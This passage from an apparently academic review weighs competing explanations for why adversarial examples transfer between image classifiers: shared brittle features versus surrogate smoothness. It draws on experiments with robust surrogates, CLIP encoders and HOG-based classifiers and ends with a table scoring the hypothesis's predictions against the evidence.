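To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, Springer and colleagues built test images with the method used for D_R, which matches a robust network's activations. In principle, only robust features in these images indicated the right label. They then used the images to test networks that had in principle learned only non-robust features, because they were trained on perturbed, relabelled images. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained on the shifted-target set should have scored below chance.

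It scored slightly above chance. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was between 11.0% and 14.3% for robust networks with training budgets from 1/32 to 1, where guessing gives 10%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the equivalent network scored 20.2% to 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%. The ImageNet result is respectable, but the CIFAR-10 result is weak, partly because the CIFAR-10 network classified only 21.9% of ordinary photographs correctly.

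The method also assumes that images built from a robust network's activations contain no useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since networks trained on D_R seemed to learn non-robust features again. These features would produce above-chance scores even without entanglement. But entanglement would also explain Crawford and colleagues' finding, because an image that reproduces robust features would also reproduce some of the non-robust features entangled with them. The two explanations may therefore be equivalent.

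The evidence on universality is better. Springer and colleagues gave the same kind of test images to a standard network. It correctly classified 58.3% of the images that matched another standard network's activations, 83.7% of those that matched a network with a training budget of 1/32, and 56.3% of those that matched a network with a training budget of 1. Standard networks therefore recognise a slightly robust network's features more readily than each other's.

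*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* reports a similar pattern for attacks. Springer and colleagues perturbed 990 photographs so that the surrogate's activations resembled those for each of ten other photographs, then compared the activations inside the target model. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 at a training budget of 0.1 and 0.333 at 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to about 0.206, then fell to 0.086. The peaks are close to the training budgets that gave the best targeted transfer. The averages can't be compared between target models, because CLIP's average was 0.529 even with a standard surrogate, whose targeted examples hardly ever fooled it.

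### A rival explanation: smoother surrogates

Zhang and colleagues explain the same peak without any reference to universal features. They point to two quantities. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image. Smoothness concerns how fast the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes, which they measure by the largest curvature σ of the loss. If the loss is at a minimum for the original image, the worst perturbation within a budget ε raises it by roughly

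½ · σ · ε²

Adversarial training penalises the increase in loss that small input perturbations cause, so it flattens the loss around each input. An attack on a surrogate with a smooth loss follows a direction that keeps raising the loss over a long distance, while an attack on a surrogate with a jagged loss follows local bumps that other models don't have.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. As the training budget grew, smoothness improved very quickly at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity fell throughout. They infer that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small budgets but not at larger ones. They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training adds images that lie off the natural data manifold.

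This is awkward for the universality account. In the calculation with ten details, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and a standard model's should rise from an average of 0.2 to 0.45 as the surrogate relies on more of the details, but the measured cosine falls. A defender can fairly reply that gradients at a single point are a poor guide to shared weaknesses, as *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* showed. Springer and colleagues also found that overlap rose when they measured it at the end of a full attack. But this reply implies that the shape of the surrogate's loss, as well as its features, affects what an attack finds.

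The SAM surrogate is stronger evidence for the same point. SAM training uses no adversarial examples, and Crawford and colleagues found that a SAM network had almost no robustness at 8/255. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the SAM surrogate transferred better than the adversarially trained one, so robustness isn't necessary for good transfer. SAM's removal of bugs can't explain the gain from 46.1% to 77.7% in average targeted transfer at 8/255, because Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs in standard networks at that budget.

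Smoothness alone doesn't make a surrogate transfer well. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but their adversarial examples transferred much worse. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer that rises with both smoothness and gradient similarity, but the bound depends on the least favourable image in the distribution, so it gives little indication of which quantity matters more in practice.

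The peak also shifts with the attacker's loss function, which suggests that features don't fully explain it. With the loss that gave the strongest results on ImageNet, a training budget of 0.1 was better than 1 for eight of ten targets. With ordinary cross-entropy, 1 was better for eight of ten. If transfer declined only because the surrogate had discarded features, changing the loss should not move the peak this much.

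The hypothesis survives the slight-robustness result in an amended form, in which the most fragile features are the least widely shared and transfer relies mostly on features that are fragile at the attacker's budget but slightly sturdier than the rest. It is still unclear whether shared features or smoothness contributes more to transfer. A relabelling experiment would help, in which someone perturbs images using surrogates with training budgets of 0, 1/32, 1/16 and so on, relabels them, and trains new standard networks on each set. If universal features cause the peak, the new networks should learn most from the surrogates that transfer best. Ilyas and colleagues' control with a source model trained at 0.5 covers only the far end of that range, where learning had mostly collapsed.

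### Strongly robust surrogates

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four standard ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. Each group contained a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and two transformers, a ViT and a Swin. For each model, they mapped whether increasing each pixel value of an image would raise the loss, lower it or barely change it. They then computed the cosine similarity between two models' maps, averaged over 100 images.

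The similarity was near zero between standard models and between standard and robust models, but clearly positive between robust models, even across architectures. Robust models' maps are mostly blank outside the main object. These blank areas alone can't create the similarity, because the cosine is positive only if the signs agree where both maps are active.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used plain PGD on images that every model classified correctly. They ran a parallel test on systems that answer questions about pictures, changing only the visual encoder, which was either the standard CLIP or one of three robust encoders. The table gives average untargeted transfer rates at two L-infinity budgets.

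| Surrogate and target | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 to the other standard classifiers | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Robust classifiers to other robust classifiers | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Standard CLIP to robust encoders | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Robust encoders to standard CLIP | 1.8% | 29.7% |
| Robust encoders to other robust encoders | 8.2% | 30.7% |

Direct attacks on the robust classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time at 4/255, so the 5.8% success rate of transferred examples, though low, was nearly a fifth of the rate for direct attacks.

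Among standard models, low similarity went with low transfer, as the hypothesis predicts. But the low similarity counts against the broader idea that standard models generally learn the same brittle features. The four architectures are very different from one another, though, and Wang and colleagues did not test two standard models of the same architecture, where earlier experiments had found plenty of transfer. Their measurement also uses the sign of the gradient at a single image, which has the weakness already mentioned, and standard networks' gradients are especially noisy.

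The hypothesis predicts that strongly robust surrogates should transfer poorly to standard targets, and at a perturbation size of 4/255 they do. Examples made on robust encoders fooled the CLIP system 1.8% of the time on average, compared with 35.0% for a direct attack. Transfer was also low between two ResNet-50s, even though they shared an architecture. Examples from the robust model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time, and only 0.4% transferred from the standard model to the robust one.

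At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the prediction fails badly. Robust encoders' examples fooled the CLIP system 29.7% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a direct attack. PGD examples from a robust Swin fooled the four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that perturbations this large damage the visible content of the image, which would make any model do worse. That may be part of the explanation, but Springer and colleagues' targeted examples at the same budget made other models give one chosen label out of 1,000, which indiscriminate damage would not do. Their surrogates were less robust, however.

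The hypothesis can explain why attacks on robust surrogates transfer at 16/255, the customary budget on ImageNet. A perturbation that large can also reverse the features a robust model keeps, and standard models use those features too, so the attacks would transfer through them. If so, much of the transfer measured at this budget may have little to do with features too faint for people to see.

### Classifiers built on hand-designed features

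The targets discussed so far all learned their own features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial examples made on a VGG-16 against classifiers whose only input is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the direction and strength of edges in each small patch of an image. The classifiers were a nearest-neighbour method, a decision tree, two support vector machines and a small neural network, tested on CIFAR-10 with eight HOG configurations.

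If the VGG-16 relies on fine edge patterns that predict the class, HOG classifiers trained on the same photographs might learn some of the same patterns, so the hypothesis would predict partial transfer. At a budget of 4/255, the one-step attack reduced the accuracy of the non-neural classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. It reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older neural network, by 14.4%.

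These figures are much less impressive than they look, because Hsain and colleagues perturbed the same images they had trained the classifiers on. In their baseline configuration, the support vector machine with a curved boundary was right on 74.3% of the original images and 31.0% of the perturbed ones. But in cross-validation, it was right on only 33.4% of the images held out from training. The nearest-neighbour method fell from 54.3% to 30.4%, but it had scored 26.9% on held-out images. Most of the accuracy these two classifiers lost under attack may have come from memorizing particular training images.

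The result for the linear support vector machine is more believable. It scored 42.0% on its training images and 41.3% on held-out ones, so it had memorised little, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 27.4%. But the experiment didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, which would also add spurious edges to smooth areas.

The one-step attack did more damage than PGD for every classifier and configuration. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to details of the surrogate that HOG discards. Plain distortion is at least as likely an explanation, since the one-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD often changes pixels by less. A targeted attack on held-out photographs would be a much better test, because there is no reason to expect random edges to push a classifier towards the class the attacker chose.

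### The predictions against the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data increases transfer. | Among deepfake detectors, it added 3.19 points under one attack and 19.03 under another. | Supported, though the size of the effect depends on the attack |
| A surrogate's accuracy matters less than the features it shares with the target. | Mixup and CutMix surrogates generalised well and transferred badly. | Supported, but label smoothing also reduced transfer, for no clear reason |
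| Transfer to standard models falls steadily as the surrogate becomes more robust. | Transfer peaked at slight robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. | Wrong; the hypothesis must add that the most fragile features are the least shared |
| Strongly robust surrogates transfer poorly to standard models. | Robust encoders' examples fooled the CLIP system 1.8% of the time at 4/255 and 29.7% at 16/255. | True only at small budgets |
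| Standard surrogates transfer poorly to robust models. | Examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust one 0.4% of the time at 4/255. | Supported |
| Standard models with different architectures share brittle features. | Their sensitivity maps had almost nothing in common, and 2.8% of examples transferred at 4/255. | Doubtful for very different architectures |
| Classifiers with hand-designed features share some weaknesses with neural networks. | A linear classifier on HOG features fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. | Barely tested without a noise control |
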